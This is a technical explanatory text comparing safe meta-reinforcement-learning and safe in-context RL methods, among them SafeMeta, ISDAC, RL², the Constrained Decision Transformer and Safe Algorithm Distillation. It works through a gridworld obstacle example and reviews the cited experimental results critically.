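MAML's objective evaluates only the adapted weights $\theta_i'$. The episode that supplies data for the update runs on the starting weights, and its costs aren't included in the objective. During training, an agent could hit ten obstacles in episode 1 without penalty if the resulting update led to good performance in episode 2. The objective is therefore poorly suited to a budget that applies to every episode.

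Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, constrain the starting policy as well. Moeini and colleagues call this method SafeMeta. Its adaptation step has a closed-form solution, meaning that a formula gives the new policy directly. For one constraint it is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \exp\Bigl( f_\phi(s,a) + \tfrac{1}{\eta}\bigl[A(s,a) - u\,A_c(s,a)\bigr] \Bigr).$$

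Here $f_\phi$ is the score that the starting policy gives an action. The advantage $A$ is how much more return the action brings than the starting policy's average in that state, and $A_c$ is the same comparison for cost. The algorithm solves for the Lagrange multiplier $u$ at each step instead of adjusting it over many rounds of training. A larger $\eta$ keeps the new policy closer to the old one.

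In the cell beside the obstacle, suppose the moves again have equal probabilities. Entering the obstacle has a cost of 1 and the other moves have a cost of 0, so the average is 0.25 and the cost advantages are 0.75 for "right" and −0.25 for the rest. If the reward advantages are all 0, $u = 2$ and $\eta = 1$, the probability of "right" falls from 25% to 4%. The formula takes little computation once the advantages are known, but the algorithm must estimate them from data on the new task. MAML's training also has to differentiate through the adaptation step, which requires second derivatives of the loss (the Hessian). SafeMeta avoids this heavy computation. *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning* reports up to 70% faster training and 50% faster testing.

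### What "anytime safety" assumes

Xu and Zhu claim "anytime safety" for this method, meaning that every policy in the sequence of adaptations meets the cost limit. They argue by induction. If the current policy meets the limit on the new task and the parameter that restricts the step size is set properly, then the next policy also meets the limit and earns at least as much return. Another step can then start from that policy.

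The induction requires a safe first policy, so training requires that policy to stay within the limit on every task in the training distribution. This is possible only if a single policy is safe on all of them. In SafeDarkRoom, staying at the center is such a policy, but it gives the agent no information about the map. On a map from outside the distribution, the first policy may be unsafe. For example, a policy that moves quickly to the edge to avoid obstacles near the center would be a bad start on a map with its obstacles at the edge.

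Another problem is that the guarantee for this adaptation assumes the test task is known, as Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) point out in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*. An agent that has hit one obstacle out of 25 can estimate the cost of entering that cell, but it has no cost data for cells it never entered. The advantages in the formula are therefore partly guesses, and the proof doesn't cover them.

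Even when the task is known, Xu and Zhu's method has to trade safety against return. If training allows the starting policy no slack, the adapted policy meets the limit strictly, but the near-optimality result compares it only with the best policy under a tighter limit. If training allows enough slack for a comparison with the true optimum, the adapted policy may exceed the limit, and the bound on the excess contains the factor $4\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the discount factor Moeini and colleagues used for this baseline, that factor is 39,600, so the bound is too loose to be informative unless the other terms are tiny.

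Ni and Kamgarpour aim to keep an agent safe on a task that is unknown at the start. In training, they collect near-optimal policies for a range of tasks, plus one policy that is safe on all of them. On the new task, the algorithm mixes the safe policy with the near-optimal ones and adjusts the mixture as it learns which of them suit the task. They prove that, with high probability, every mixture used during learning is safe, and they tested the method in a gridworld.

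A mixture here means that the agent draws one policy at the start and follows it throughout, and "safe" again refers to expected cost. The policy it draws may therefore exceed the budget even though the mixture as a whole meets it. The proof also requires a policy that satisfies the constraint with some margin on every possible task.

Older work on meta-reinforcement learning has different aims. *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Khattar, Ding and colleagues (2023), bounds the average reward shortfall and average constraint violation across tasks for gradient-based meta-learning. The bounds are tighter when the tasks are similar. Even if these averages are low, the agent can do badly on one task, which matters to the user who has that task.

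*MESA* (2021), by Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues, adapts a model of risk instead of starting from a safe policy. It first trains a safety critic on recorded data from environments with different dynamics, then adapts the critic with a small dataset from the test environment. It combines the adapted critic with a recovery policy that steers the agent away from danger during learning. In SafeDarkRoom, that small dataset could include the collision from episode 1. If the critic were adapted between the two episodes, it might then trigger the recovery policy beside the obstacle.

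All of these weight-changing methods need more than a forward pass on the user's device. Moeini and colleagues note that gradients may not be available after release, that the updates can need careful tuning, and that fine-tuning may erase what the network has learned. An in-context agent avoids these problems because the device only has to run the network.

### Inferring the task with fixed weights

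Some meta-RL methods adapt to a new task without changing their weights. PEARL and VariBAD, two well-known examples without a safety mechanism, pass the agent's experience through an encoder, a network that compresses it into a short list of numbers describing the task. The policy reads this list along with the current state, and only the list changes on a new task. Even so, writers commonly contrast safe meta-RL with safe in-context RL by whether the weights change. Moeini and colleagues do so, writing that safe meta-RL methods rely on parameter updates to adapt, which is true of their two baselines but not of the whole field.

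A safe version needs a context encoder that accounts for costs. Moeini and colleagues describe one by Guan, Xue and colleagues (2024), who trained it with cost labels and contrastive learning, which pulls the encodings of similar examples together and pushes those of different examples apart. The encoder is meant to distinguish tasks by their safety constraints. In the Q-barrier experiments, Kwon and colleagues also gave the safe meta-RL baselines a context encoder, so those baselines combine the two approaches.

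Li and colleagues go further with ISDAC (Information Safety Dual Actor-Critic), which keeps all trained weights fixed on the test task. It treats safety as a property of the state together with the agent's belief about the task. If only two maps are possible, both equally likely, and only one has the obstacle two cells to the right of the center, then stepping into that cell is safe with probability 0.5 before the collision. After the collision, the agent rules out the other map, so the probability from the same position drops to 0 because the agent's belief has changed.

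ISDAC learns a critic $Q_h$ for the probability that the agent stays safe from now on. In the discounted form that Li and colleagues use for training, it satisfies

$$Q_h(s,u) = (1-\gamma_h)\,g(s) + \gamma_h\, g(s)\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[V_h(s')\bigr],$$

where $s$ contains both the position and the belief, $u$ is the action, $g(s)$ is 1 in a safe state and 0 in an unsafe one, and $V_h(s')$ is the safety value of the next state. The discount has a concrete meaning: $Q_h$ is the probability of staying safe if the episode ends at random after each step with probability $1-\gamma_h$. When the reward-seeking policy proposes an action with a $Q_h$ below a threshold close to 1, a second policy trained only for safety replaces it. Exact beliefs are intractable in larger problems, so the encoder approximates them.

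In episode 2, this filter would block the step into the known obstacle if the encoder kept enough information about it. But ISDAC has no cost budget that would allow collisions. It requires the agent never to enter an unsafe state, so the agent can't learn the map of SafeDarkRoom by hitting obstacles.

The experiments don't test that kind of discovery either. In one, a simulated HalfCheetah must match a target speed that varies by task between 0 and 3, while keeping its speed at or below 1.5. The limit is the same in all 100 training tasks and all 30 test tasks, so the agent has to infer only its goal. ISDAC kept violations near zero at a competitive return, whereas PEARL with a Lagrangian cost constraint did not get violations close to zero. Li and colleagues left Xu and Zhu's method and two other optimization-based methods out of the comparison because they couldn't get these methods to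 perform satisfactorily within the interaction budget.

### RL² and memory across episodes

The meta-RL method closest to in-context reinforcement learning, *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016), predates that term. It trains a recurrent neural network, which reads its input one step at a time and carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. The network receives the current state, the last action, its reward, and a flag that marks the end of an episode. A trial consists of several episodes on one task. The network keeps its hidden state between episodes of a trial and resets it when the next trial starts with a different task.

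The training objective is the total reward of the whole trial, so exploring in one episode can increase the reward in the next. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the weight updates as slow learning and the changing hidden state as implicit fast adaptation. Many researchers count in-context reinforcement learning as a kind of meta-RL because it has the same two levels. Training across tasks sets the weights, and the agent learns within one task through changes in its memory.

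Duan and colleagues tested this in mazes that the agent saw through a camera, training it with two episodes per maze. On 1,000 new mazes of the same size, the average length of successful paths fell from 52.4 steps in the first episode to 39.1 in the second. In larger mazes it fell from 180.1 to 151.8. Three further episodes brought no more improvement, which is unsurprising for a network trained with only two. Sometimes the agent appeared to have forgotten the target's location and searched again.

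In an appendix, Moeini and colleagues distinguish the fields differently. They write that some meta-RL methods use recurrent networks but are episodic because "their hidden states reset between episodes." This is true of some recurrent policies, but not of RL². Duan and colleagues tried resetting part of RL²'s hidden state at each new episode and found no improvement over keeping all of it. In their main text, Moeini and colleagues list RL² among the methods for in-context reinforcement learning.

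The distinction depends on whether the agent's memory persists across episodes and whether training rewards the agent for using that memory in the next episode. It doesn't depend on whether the method uses a recurrent network or a transformer, or whether it is called meta-RL or in-context learning. RL² keeps its memory across episodes and is trained to use it, so it would fit the problem statement for safe in-context reinforcement learning if its input included costs and its training included a constraint.

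SCARED and RL² differ in how they store past experience. In the maze and bandit experiments, RL² had to fit everything it kept into a hidden state of 256 numbers. The transformer in SCARED reads a sequence of up to 1,500 steps, enough for all 50 episodes of a SafeDarkRoom deployment. The collision stays in that sequence unchanged, whereas a recurrent network retains information about it only if training has made the network keep it and the information survives every later update of the hidden state.

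Moeini and colleagues also argue that most meta-RL methods without weight updates only match a new task to a similar training task. The earlier bandit test, in which RL² fell behind Algorithm Distillation once the better arms had switched places, fits this view, though it is one small test. The training method may explain part of the gap. On bandits with 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² collected an average reward of 438.9, against 463.7 for the Gittins index, a rule designed for such problems. When Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate recorded runs of that rule, it performed as well as the rule, which shows that the network could represent the necessary strategy even though reinforcement learning had not found it.

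### Two meanings of "episodic"

In one sense, a policy is episodic if its memory ends with the episode. Examples are a recurrent network whose state is reset after each episode and a policy that reads only the last few observations. Within episode 1, such an agent can avoid re-entering the obstacle it has just hit. But at the start of episode 2, its input is the same as it was at the start of episode 1, so it chooses "right" with the same probability.

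Episodic control means almost the opposite. Here the agent writes its experiences into a table and looks them up later, across as many episodes as the table holds. In Neural Episodic Control (2017), Pritzel, Uria and colleagues kept one table per action. Each entry pairs a key $h_i$, the network's encoding of a state, with a value $v_i$, an estimate of the return after taking that action there. The estimate for a new state with encoding $h$ is a weighted average of stored values:

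$$Q(h,a) = \sum_i w_i\, v_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{k(h,h_i)}{\sum_j k(h,h_j)}, \qquad k(h,h_i) = \frac{1}{\lVert h-h_i\rVert^2 + \varepsilon}.$$

The method stores returns, but the same table could store costs. Suppose the entries for "right" are a cost of 1 at the cell beside the obstacle and 0 at a cell whose encoding is at distance 1 from the first. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, a lookup from the cell beside the obstacle gives an estimated cost of 0.999. The agent could use this estimate in episode 2 after a single collision, without a gradient step. For a state whose encoding is equally far from both keys, the estimate is 0.5 whether or not an obstacle is there. How well the table generalizes therefore depends on the encoder, which Neural Episodic Control trains by gradient descent while the agent plays.

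Newer agents combine such a store with a transformer. The Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer of Schmied, Paischer and colleagues (2024) keeps past experience in an external memory and copies only relevant stretches into the context. This saves computation, because the network no longer has to process the whole history before every action. However, the search rule then determines whether the collision reaches the network. A rule that favors high-return experiences could skip episode 1, since the agent earned nothing in it.

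### Transformers that read a cost budget

The Constrained Decision Transformer, by Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), superficially resembles a safe in-context agent because it is a transformer, it reads past states and actions, and the user can set a cost budget without retraining it. But it was designed for offline safe reinforcement learning, in which a policy trains on recorded episodes without acting in the environment.

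During training, each recorded step is labeled with the return and the cost that followed it in that episode. The network learns to predict the recorded action from these labels and the preceding steps. At test time, the user replaces the labels with a desired return and a cost budget, and both numbers fall as rewards and costs come in. The two requests can conflict, for example if the user asks for a return of 1 at a cost of 0 on a map where no recorded episode achieved both. Liu and colleagues therefore added training examples that pair such an overambitious return target with the best recorded episode within the cost limit.

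Unlike an in-context learner, the network can't use its collision with the obstacle in episode 1 when it starts episode 2. Its context covers only recent steps of the current episode, and the return target and budget are back at their initial values, so it outputs the same probabilities as before. A lower budget would make it act like the more cautious episodes in its data, but that caution wouldn't be specific to this obstacle. Copying the steps from episode 1 into the context wouldn't necessarily help, because the network was trained on single episodes and never learned to use steps from earlier ones.

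Successors from 2025 address other weaknesses. In *Safe Decision Transformer with Learning-Based Constraints*, Wang and Zhou (2025) note that the original often can't combine good parts of different episodes. Suppose one recorded episode avoids the obstacles at first but misses the goal, and another hits two obstacles early but then reaches it. The best behavior combines the start of the first with the end of the second. Their method, CQDT, relabels the recorded episodes with learned value estimates so that the network can learn such combinations.

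In *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Su, Peng and colleagues criticize these networks for treating the return target and the budget alike, even though the target can be flexible and the budget should be a rigid limit. The problem arises partly because the network learns to associate an input of 5 with what an agent did in episodes whose total cost was exactly 5. Given that input, it therefore aims for a cost of about 5, when the user wanted at most 5. Su and colleagues find that this makes safety unreliable, especially when costs develop in ways that the data didn't cover.

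CoPDT, from *Adaptable Safe Policy Learning from Multi-task Data with Constraint Prioritized Decision Transformer*, is the successor closest to in-context learning. It trains on several tasks at once and identifies which constraint applies from a prompt with sparse cost signals, which only mark whether a cost occurred. It then sets its own return target from that constraint and the budget. On a standard offline benchmark, it satisfied the constraints in more than twice as many tasks as earlier methods of this type. A prompt that contained the collision could help it recognize a kind of constraint from training, but it was not built to search an unfamiliar map over 50 episodes, with each attempt building on the last.

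The architecture itself doesn't prevent such learning. Moeini and colleagues used a Constrained Decision Transformer as the backbone of Safe AD, their version of Algorithm Distillation for constrained tasks.

### The families side by side

Each method in the table runs on a new task as described above. The last column is about the obstacle the agent hit once in episode 1.

| Family | What changes on the new task | What it keeps, and for how long | Computation on the new task | The obstacle in episode 2 |
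|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML with penalty | Weights | A diffuse trace in the weights, until later updates overwrite it | Gradient steps | Somewhat less likely to hit it |
| SafeMeta | Policy, by a closed-form step | Same as MAML | Estimating advantages, solving for the multiplier | Much less likely, if the cost estimates are good |
| Latent-belief methods (PEARL, ISDAC) | Inferred description of the task | A short summary, while context accumulates | Forward passes of encoder and policy; ISDAC adds a safety check | ISDAC can block the step, if the summary includes the obstacle |
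| RL² | Hidden state | A fixed-size memory, until the trial ends | One recurrent step per action | Can avoid it, if the memory has kept it |
| Recurrent policy with reset | Hidden state | Current episode only | One recurrent step per action | Same risk as in episode 1 |
| Episodic control | Table of experiences; in the original also the weights | Individual entries, until newer ones displace them | A lookup per action; in the original also gradient steps | Can avoid it, if the table stores costs |
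| Constrained Decision Transformer | Context, return target and remaining budget | Recent steps of the current episode | One forward pass per action | Same risk as in episode 1 |
| Safe in-context RL | Context and remaining budget | The record itself, across episodes, as far as the context reaches | One forward pass over a long record per action | Can avoid it, if training taught the network to use recorded costs |

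## Training on recorded learning histories

Safe algorithm distillation (Safe AD) applies Algorithm Distillation to constrained tasks. It trains a transformer to imitate the recorded learning history of a safe reinforcement learning algorithm, including its mistakes. The transformer never acts during training, so it can only learn the kinds of cautious behavior that appear in that history.

### Imitating PPO-Lagrangian

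For the first version, Moeini and colleagues recorded PPO-Lagrangian, the algorithm that adjusts its price on cost during training. In SafeDarkRoom they ran it with cost limits of 0, 2.5 and 5 and recorded 50,000 steps of learning for each limit. Unlike reward-only Algorithm Distillation, Safe AD includes a cost in every recorded step and gives the network two further inputs, a return-to-go target and a cost input. For discrete actions, the loss is

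$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log \pi_\theta\bigl(A_t^k \mid S_t^k,\, H_t^k,\, G_t,\, G_{c,t}\bigr)\bigr].$$

Here $H_t^k$ is the record before step $t$ of episode $k$, $G_t$ is the return input, and $G_{c,t}$ is the cost input. A step adds 1.39 to the loss if the network gives the recorded move a probability of 25%, and 0.11 if the probability is 90%.

For the simulated robots, the network outputs a single action, and the loss is the squared distance between this action and the recorded one. Predicting the average of the recorded actions minimizes this loss, but the average can be dangerous. If the recorded agent passed a hazard on the left half the time and on the right the other half, the average leads straight into it. The later version of Safe AD predicts a normal distribution, which can be wide where the recorded actions vary but is still centered on their average.

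A run of 50,000 steps contains at least 1,666 episodes, but the network in SafeDarkRoom takes only 100 steps as input, a little more than three full-length episodes. Three consecutive episodes would be almost alike and show no learning, so Moeini and colleagues sampled episodes from early, middle and late stages of each run. The return input helps the network identify which stage an episode comes from.

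### Future cost or remaining budget

In the first version, as in the Constrained Decision Transformer, the cost input during training is the total cost the recorded agent incurred over the rest of the episode, which is known only in hindsight. At test time, the user enters a target instead. In the A-Lag paper, Kwon and colleagues replaced this input with the remaining budget, which is known at every step.

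Suppose a recorded agent has a budget of 10 collisions and hits obstacles at steps 4, 12 and 20. In the first version, the cost input starts at 3, the number of collisions still to come, and drops by one after each collision. In the later version, it starts at the budget of 10 and drops in the same way, ending at 7. A user who tolerates up to ten collisions enters 10. For the later network, this input matches the recorded episode, in which the agent was allowed ten collisions and had three. For the earlier network, it matches episodes in which ten collisions were still to come.

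Because the labels are assigned in hindsight, they also depend partly on luck. Suppose two recorded agents each step into an unexplored cell. One hits an obstacle, so its label before the step is at least 1. The other finds the cell empty and has no collisions afterwards, so its label is 0. The network can then learn to associate a label of 0 with risky steps that happened to end well. If a user enters 0 on a new map because no collision is acceptable, the network may take similar risks, and whether it collides will depend on where the obstacles are.

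The later version fixes this for cost but not for reward, because its return input during training is still the reward that the agent went on to collect. In most training maps the goal is near the center, so episodes with a high return label tend to be ones where the agent searched there. A high target return at test time could therefore keep the agent searching the center when the goal is at the edge.

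The choice of targets can also cause problems. When Kwon and colleagues reran Safe AD as a baseline for the Q-barrier, they set the return target in SafeDarkRoom to the budget divided by 15, with a minimum of 0.1. A budget of 3 therefore gave a return target of 0.2, which the network had never seen as a label in training because episode returns there are either 0 or 1. This rule also lowers the return target when the budget is small, which may explain some of the passivity observed in the experiments.

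### How the first version failed

In SafeDarkRoom, the first Safe AD learned in context. Its return rose and its cost fell over the episodes of a deployment, though more slowly than with SCARED, the method that trains by trial and error. Safe AD also needed about 4 million steps of interaction, including the recording, compared with 1 million for SCARED, and its network had about 25 million weights, compared with 6 million.

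In the navigation tasks, Safe AD failed to increase return while reducing cost. Poor tuning doesn't seem to be the main reason. Kwon and colleagues optimized Safe AD's hyperparameters for the Q-barrier comparison, and the baselines still either failed to reduce cost consistently or gave up return to do so. In the A-Lag paper, Kwon and colleagues report that a later evaluation of the original models found a success rate of about 5% with the Car robot. Cost was also low, but a robot that makes little progress touches few hazards.

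The running robots did worst. Their return stayed below zero in every episode. HalfCheetah never incurred any cost, because it had not learned to run and so never broke the speed limit. In the standard version of HalfCheetah, the reward is forward speed minus a small penalty for effort, so a negative return means that the robot hardly moved forward.

The first Safe AD also didn't respond usefully to its inputs. When Moeini and colleagues raised the cost and return targets together, they expected bolder behavior and higher returns but found random patterns.

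### Possible causes

One possible cause is the range of cost limits in the recordings. The grid recordings used three limits, but the robot recordings all used a limit of 0. Moeini and colleagues chose this deliberately, because a single run goes from high-cost exploration to nearly cost-free behavior and so produces many different cost labels. But an episode with a cost of 20 in such a run comes from early in training, when the agent was also bad at finding the goal. No recording shows a skilled agent incurring a cost of 20 because its limit allowed it, so a user who enters 20 is in effect asking for the behavior of an unskilled agent.

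This explanation fits the failure with the robots, and it may also apply to the grid, where most of the cost targets in the test were above 5, the highest limit in the recordings. But nobody has trained Safe AD on robot recordings with several limits and otherwise identical settings, so the explanation is still a guess. The robot experiments also differ from the grid experiments in their loss function and in how hard the agent is to control.

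The amount of data matters. When Moeini and colleagues trained on 5% of the SafeDarkRoom recordings, the agent behaved randomly on the test maps. For the robots, they recorded 2 to 5 million steps, more than the usual 1 to 2 million, but these came from only 8 tasks per environment, according to the A-Lag paper. With so few tasks, a network can do well in training by identifying which of the eight it has been given, and more steps from the same eight don't prevent this.

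In SafeDarkRoom, contexts of 500 and 1,000 steps gave worse results than a context of 100 steps. This is odd for a method meant to learn from history, especially since SCARED improved with longer contexts. Moeini and colleagues conclude that it is harder to learn from fixed recordings how an action affects results much later. Another possible explanation is that longer inputs need more data or a larger network, particularly as this test used a smaller base model. The 100-step context worked best, but it leaves out most of the agent's experience on the task.

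All of these tests took place in SafeDarkRoom, where Safe AD worked. They show what can make it fail, but not why it failed in the other environments.

### Noise instead of learning

Recording complete learning runs takes a lot of computation. *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation* (Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2024) proposed a less demanding method, AD-EPS, which takes a single good policy and mixes in random actions, many at first and then fewer. The resulting sequence of episodes looks like the history of an improving agent. The method worked for tasks without costs.

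Moeini and colleagues tried this in SafeDarkRoom, and the agent failed on the shifted layouts. They attribute the failure to the noise, which produces random variation where structured exploration is needed.

Suppose that in an artificial history, a random action pushes the agent into an obstacle in episode 3. The chance of entering the same cell in episode 4 depends only on the noise level and the underlying policy, and the collision changed neither. An agent that was learning would avoid the cell. Because recorded costs have no influence on later actions in the artificial history, training doesn't teach the network to use the cost tokens. The underlying policy also avoids obstacles that the agent never discovered, because it already encodes the map, and a network can't imitate this on a new map.

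### A teacher that searches and then exploits

Kwon and colleagues drew a different conclusion for the later Safe AD. If the network can only learn what is in the recordings, one can write a program that behaves as a safe in-context agent should, and record that. Their teacher doesn't know where the goal or the hazards are. It acts on the history $H$ and the remaining budget $B$ in two phases:

$$\pi_T(\cdot \mid H,B) = \begin{cases} \text{Search}(H,B) & \text{until the switching event,}\\ \text{Expert}_q(H,B) & \text{afterwards.}\end{cases}$$

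The switching event is the first reward in the grid and navigation tasks, and the first cost for the running robots, which have to find a speed limit. The index $q$ stands for the expert's quality.

In SafeDarkRoom, the teacher searches by trying moves it has not tried before. At each step it does so with probability

$$0.1 + 0.9\,\min(B/15,\,1)$$

and otherwise waits. With the full budget of 15, the probability is 1 and the teacher never waits. With 5 left it is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.4, and with nothing left it is 0.1. The teacher never repeats a move that led to a cost. When it has tried every move at its current cell, it walks to the nearest cell with an untried one.

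Under a second rule, the teacher must try a move after two waits in a row, which makes the search less cautious than these numbers alone would make it. At a probability of 0.4, it therefore needs an average of 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 = 1.96 steps per new move. At 0.1, it needs 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. If its budget stayed the same for a whole episode of 30 steps and it always had an untried move available, it would try 30 new moves with a budget of 15, about 15 with a budget of 5, and about 11 with a budget of 0. So a teacher that has used up its budget keeps taking risks at more than a third of its full rate, and a network that imitates it well will do the same. The teacher nevertheless exceeded its budget in only about 5% of its grid episodes, probably because most training goals are near the center, where it finds them early.

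The first reward shows where the goal is. The teacher then takes the shortest known path that has not incurred any cost, and stays on the goal until time runs out.

In the navigation tasks, the teacher repeatedly drives to the nearest unvisited point on a grid of points half a meter apart. A path planner adds a penalty for each 10-centimeter cell close to a place where the robot has incurred a cost. The penalty is equivalent to 0.3 meters of driving while at least half of the budget remains, and to 1,000 meters after that. Suppose the direct route crosses five such cells. While at least half of the budget remains, their penalties total 1.5 meters, so the robot drives through them if going around would add more than 1.5 meters. Once it has used over half of its budget, it takes practically any detour to avoid them.

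The running robots start slowly and speed up in increments. HalfCheetah begins at about 1 meter per second and adds about 0.5 every 25 steps if the budget allows another attempt. If it runs at 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 without cost but incurs a cost at 2.5, the limit must lie between 2.0 and 2.5. The teacher then returns to 2.0 and tries 2.25 when enough budget remains at the start of a later episode. Each test halves the interval. An attempt initially requires a reserve of about 2, so a teacher with a budget of 1 never speeds up or finds the limit.

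For all the robots, the teacher decides only where to go or how fast to run. Separate policies turn these decisions into motor commands. Kwon and colleagues trained these policies with PPO for 6 to 30 million steps.

The network may not be able to reproduce everything the teacher does, because the teacher retains information from the whole deployment. In SafeDarkRoom, a deployment lasts 50 episodes, or 1,500 steps, but the network trains on windows of 100 steps. For the running robots, the window covers two of the ten episodes. If the teacher hit an obstacle in episode 2 of SafeDarkRoom, it still avoids that cell in episode 10, but the collision is no longer in the network's window. A known goal stays in the window longer because the agent returns to it in every episode. Unless the network is given a longer window at deployment than in training, it should therefore be better at returning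 to a goal than at avoiding obstacles it hit many episodes earlier.

Half of the recordings come from a weaker expert that earns about 50% of the best expert's return. In the grid, this is the best expert with random actions mixed in, and for the robots it is an earlier stage of the motor policy. Kwon and colleagues wanted to train the network on both strong and weak behavior, but including weak recordings can reduce its return. When they varied the share of strong recordings in HalfCheetah, Safe AD's return rose from 166 with only weak recordings to 463 with only strong ones. The cost also rose, from 4.9 to 8.4. With the Point robot the trend was reversed, and the network trained only on weak experts reached the goal most often, in 20.5% of episodes against 14.2%.

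### Recording with different budgets

The teacher starts every episode of a recorded history with the same budget. In the *fixed-budget* histories, this is always the highest in the range, which is 15 in SafeDarkRoom. For the *dynamic-budget* histories, Kwon and colleagues drew a budget between 1 and 15 at random for each history, so the budget varies only from one history to another.

Suppose a user enters a budget of 5. If the network was trained with fixed budgets, its training data include a remaining budget of 5 only after the agent had incurred a cost of 10, never at the start of an episode. With dynamic budgets, many recorded episodes start with a budget near 5.

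To measure this effect, Kwon and colleagues divided the possible combinations of return target and remaining budget into a grid of 20 by 20 cells and counted how many of the recorded steps fell into each. In SafeDarkRoom, the fixed-budget recordings occupy 179 of the 400 cells and the dynamic ones all 400. They also computed a normalized entropy. If a fraction $f_i$ of all recorded steps falls into cell $i$, this is

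$$\frac{1}{\log 400}\sum_i f_i \log\frac{1}{f_i}.$$

The entropy is 1 if the steps are spread evenly over all the cells and 0 if they all fall into one. It rose from 0.549, equivalent to an even spread over 27 cells, to 0.935, equivalent to an even spread over 271.

The table compares the test results of networks trained on the two kinds of recordings. It includes A-Lag, which adds a run-time penalty on predicted cost to a network trained in the same way. The last two columns show how the results changed with dynamic budgets for Safe AD and A-Lag respectively.

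| Environment | Entropy, fixed | Entropy, dynamic | Return | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom | 0.549 | 0.935 | higher, higher | lower, lower |
| Point navigation | 0.346 | 0.551 | higher, higher | higher, higher |
| Car navigation | 0.371 | 0.560 | higher, higher | higher, lower |
| HalfCheetah | 0.707 | 0.894 | higher, higher | lower, lower |
| Ant | 0.696 | 0.906 | higher, lower | higher, lower |

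Dynamic budgets improved return in nine of ten cases and nearly doubled it in the navigation tasks, but they improved both return and cost for both methods only in SafeDarkRoom and HalfCheetah. In SafeDarkRoom, Safe AD's return rose by 0.167 and A-Lag's by 0.123, and the average cost per episode fell by about 0.8 for both. The HalfCheetah result is less stable. Safe AD's return changed by +29, −11 and +92 across three training runs.

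Entropy rose in every environment, so it alone can't predict where cost will fall. It describes the inputs the network received, not what the agent did. When Kwon and colleagues instead added up return and cost over longer stretches of the recordings, the totals from the dynamic recordings spanned a slightly narrower range in SafeDarkRoom and with the running robots, and about the same range in navigation.

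The gains also have a simpler explanation. The tests used budgets from the whole range, so only the fixed-budget networks faced conditions they hadn't trained for. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch. Under either explanation, the practical advice is to record with the budgets users are expected to enter, but the gains aren't evidence that diversity helps beyond matching the test.

### Did the teacher repair Safe AD?

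The new Safe AD is clearly better than the old one in three environments. Average return over the last three episodes of a deployment rose from negative values to 207 in HalfCheetah and 351 in Ant. The Car robot's success rate rose from about 5% to 49%, but its cost was also much higher. The Point robot's results changed little, and it still reached the goal in only 17% of episodes.

It is unclear how much of this is due to the teacher, because the new networks also trained on 64 to 309 tasks per environment instead of 8, with different settings, and the two evaluations used different test tasks and targets. Kwon and colleagues say the differences can't be attributed to the source of the recordings. They also didn't test a teacher that ignores its budget, a comparison that would show whether the budget-dependent search contributes anything.

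The return of 0.894 in SafeDarkRoom doesn't imply a success rate of 89%, because the agent apparently keeps earning reward while it stays on the goal. In the larger grid, one of the networks averaged 1.087. If each step on the goal earns 1, an agent that walks eight steps to the goal and stays there collects 23 in an episode, and an average of 0.894 would mean that the agent seldom reaches the goal. Kwon and colleagues didn't run the teacher under the same test conditions, so there is no reference value to compare this with.

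### The Constrained Decision Transformer on the same recordings

Kwon and colleagues also trained a Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) on the dynamic-budget recordings. The table gives the average return in the last three episodes and the mean cost over all episodes. In navigation, the return is the success rate.

| Environment | Return, Safe AD | Return, CDT | Mean cost, Safe AD | Mean cost, CDT |
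|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom | 0.894 | 0.010 | 3.85 | 2.14 |
| Point navigation | 0.173 | 0.326 | 10.04 | 16.98 |
| Car navigation | 0.489 | 0.468 | 14.77 | 20.97 |
| HalfCheetah | 206.7 | 284.9 | 3.70 | 22.06 |
| Ant | 350.9 | 387.0 | 5.55 | 43.24 |

In SafeDarkRoom, the CDT almost never found the goal, so its low cost is meaningless. With the running robots, it earned more reward than Safe AD, but its average cost was above 15, the highest budget any user entered. With the Point robot, it reached the goal almost twice as often as Safe AD, and its mean cost of 17 was well below the average budget of 30. On these two measures, the CDT is arguably the better method for the Point robot, though they don't show whether individual episodes stayed within their budgets.

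These results are only weak evidence about the original CDT, which receives the return target and the budget at every step. This implementation receives them once, at the beginning of the context, and unlike the original, it reads the same reward and cost tokens as Safe AD. The comparison is therefore mostly between two ways of giving the targets to similar networks. Safe AD gets the remaining budget with each state, whereas this CDT has to track its accumulated cost from the cost tokens. Its much higher costs with the running robots suggest that it does this badly. It also used Safe AD's training settings, and separate tuning might have helped it.

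### What the teacher already knows

The teacher doesn't see the task. Kwon and colleagues checked this by rerunning it on only the logged observations, and in SafeDarkRoom it reproduced every recording. The teacher isn't told where the goal is, but its program contains a lot of knowledge about the kind of task it faces. In the grid, the program is built on the assumption that the goal and obstacles stay in place between episodes, that a move that incurred a cost once will do so again, and that a systematic sweep will eventually find the goal. In navigation, it specifies how far to stay from a place where the teacher touched a hazard. For the running robots, it uses the fact that the hidden quantity is a speed limit, so the teacher can search for it by repeatedly halving an interval. People worked out this knowledge and wrote it into the program separately for each kind of environment.

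PPO-Lagrangian has no such knowledge. It is a general algorithm, so a network that had distilled it would have a general way of learning under a cost limit. The network trained on the teacher learns only to carry out a particular search plan on new maps. This is still adaptation, since the weights stay fixed and the agent finds goals whose positions it could not have memorized. But the network did not discover how to explore safely. It would be more accurate to say this of SCARED, because its training supplies only rewards, costs and a budget, and the policy has to find its own way of searching.

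The teacher needs only information that is available on a new task, so users could run it directly instead of distilling it into a network. It has a perfect memory of the deployment, and users can inspect and correct its rules, for example by removing the one that forces it to move after its budget runs out. Distillation would be worthwhile if a single network could learn from many teachers and handle tasks that none of them was written for. These experiments don't test that, because each kind of environment has its own teacher and network.

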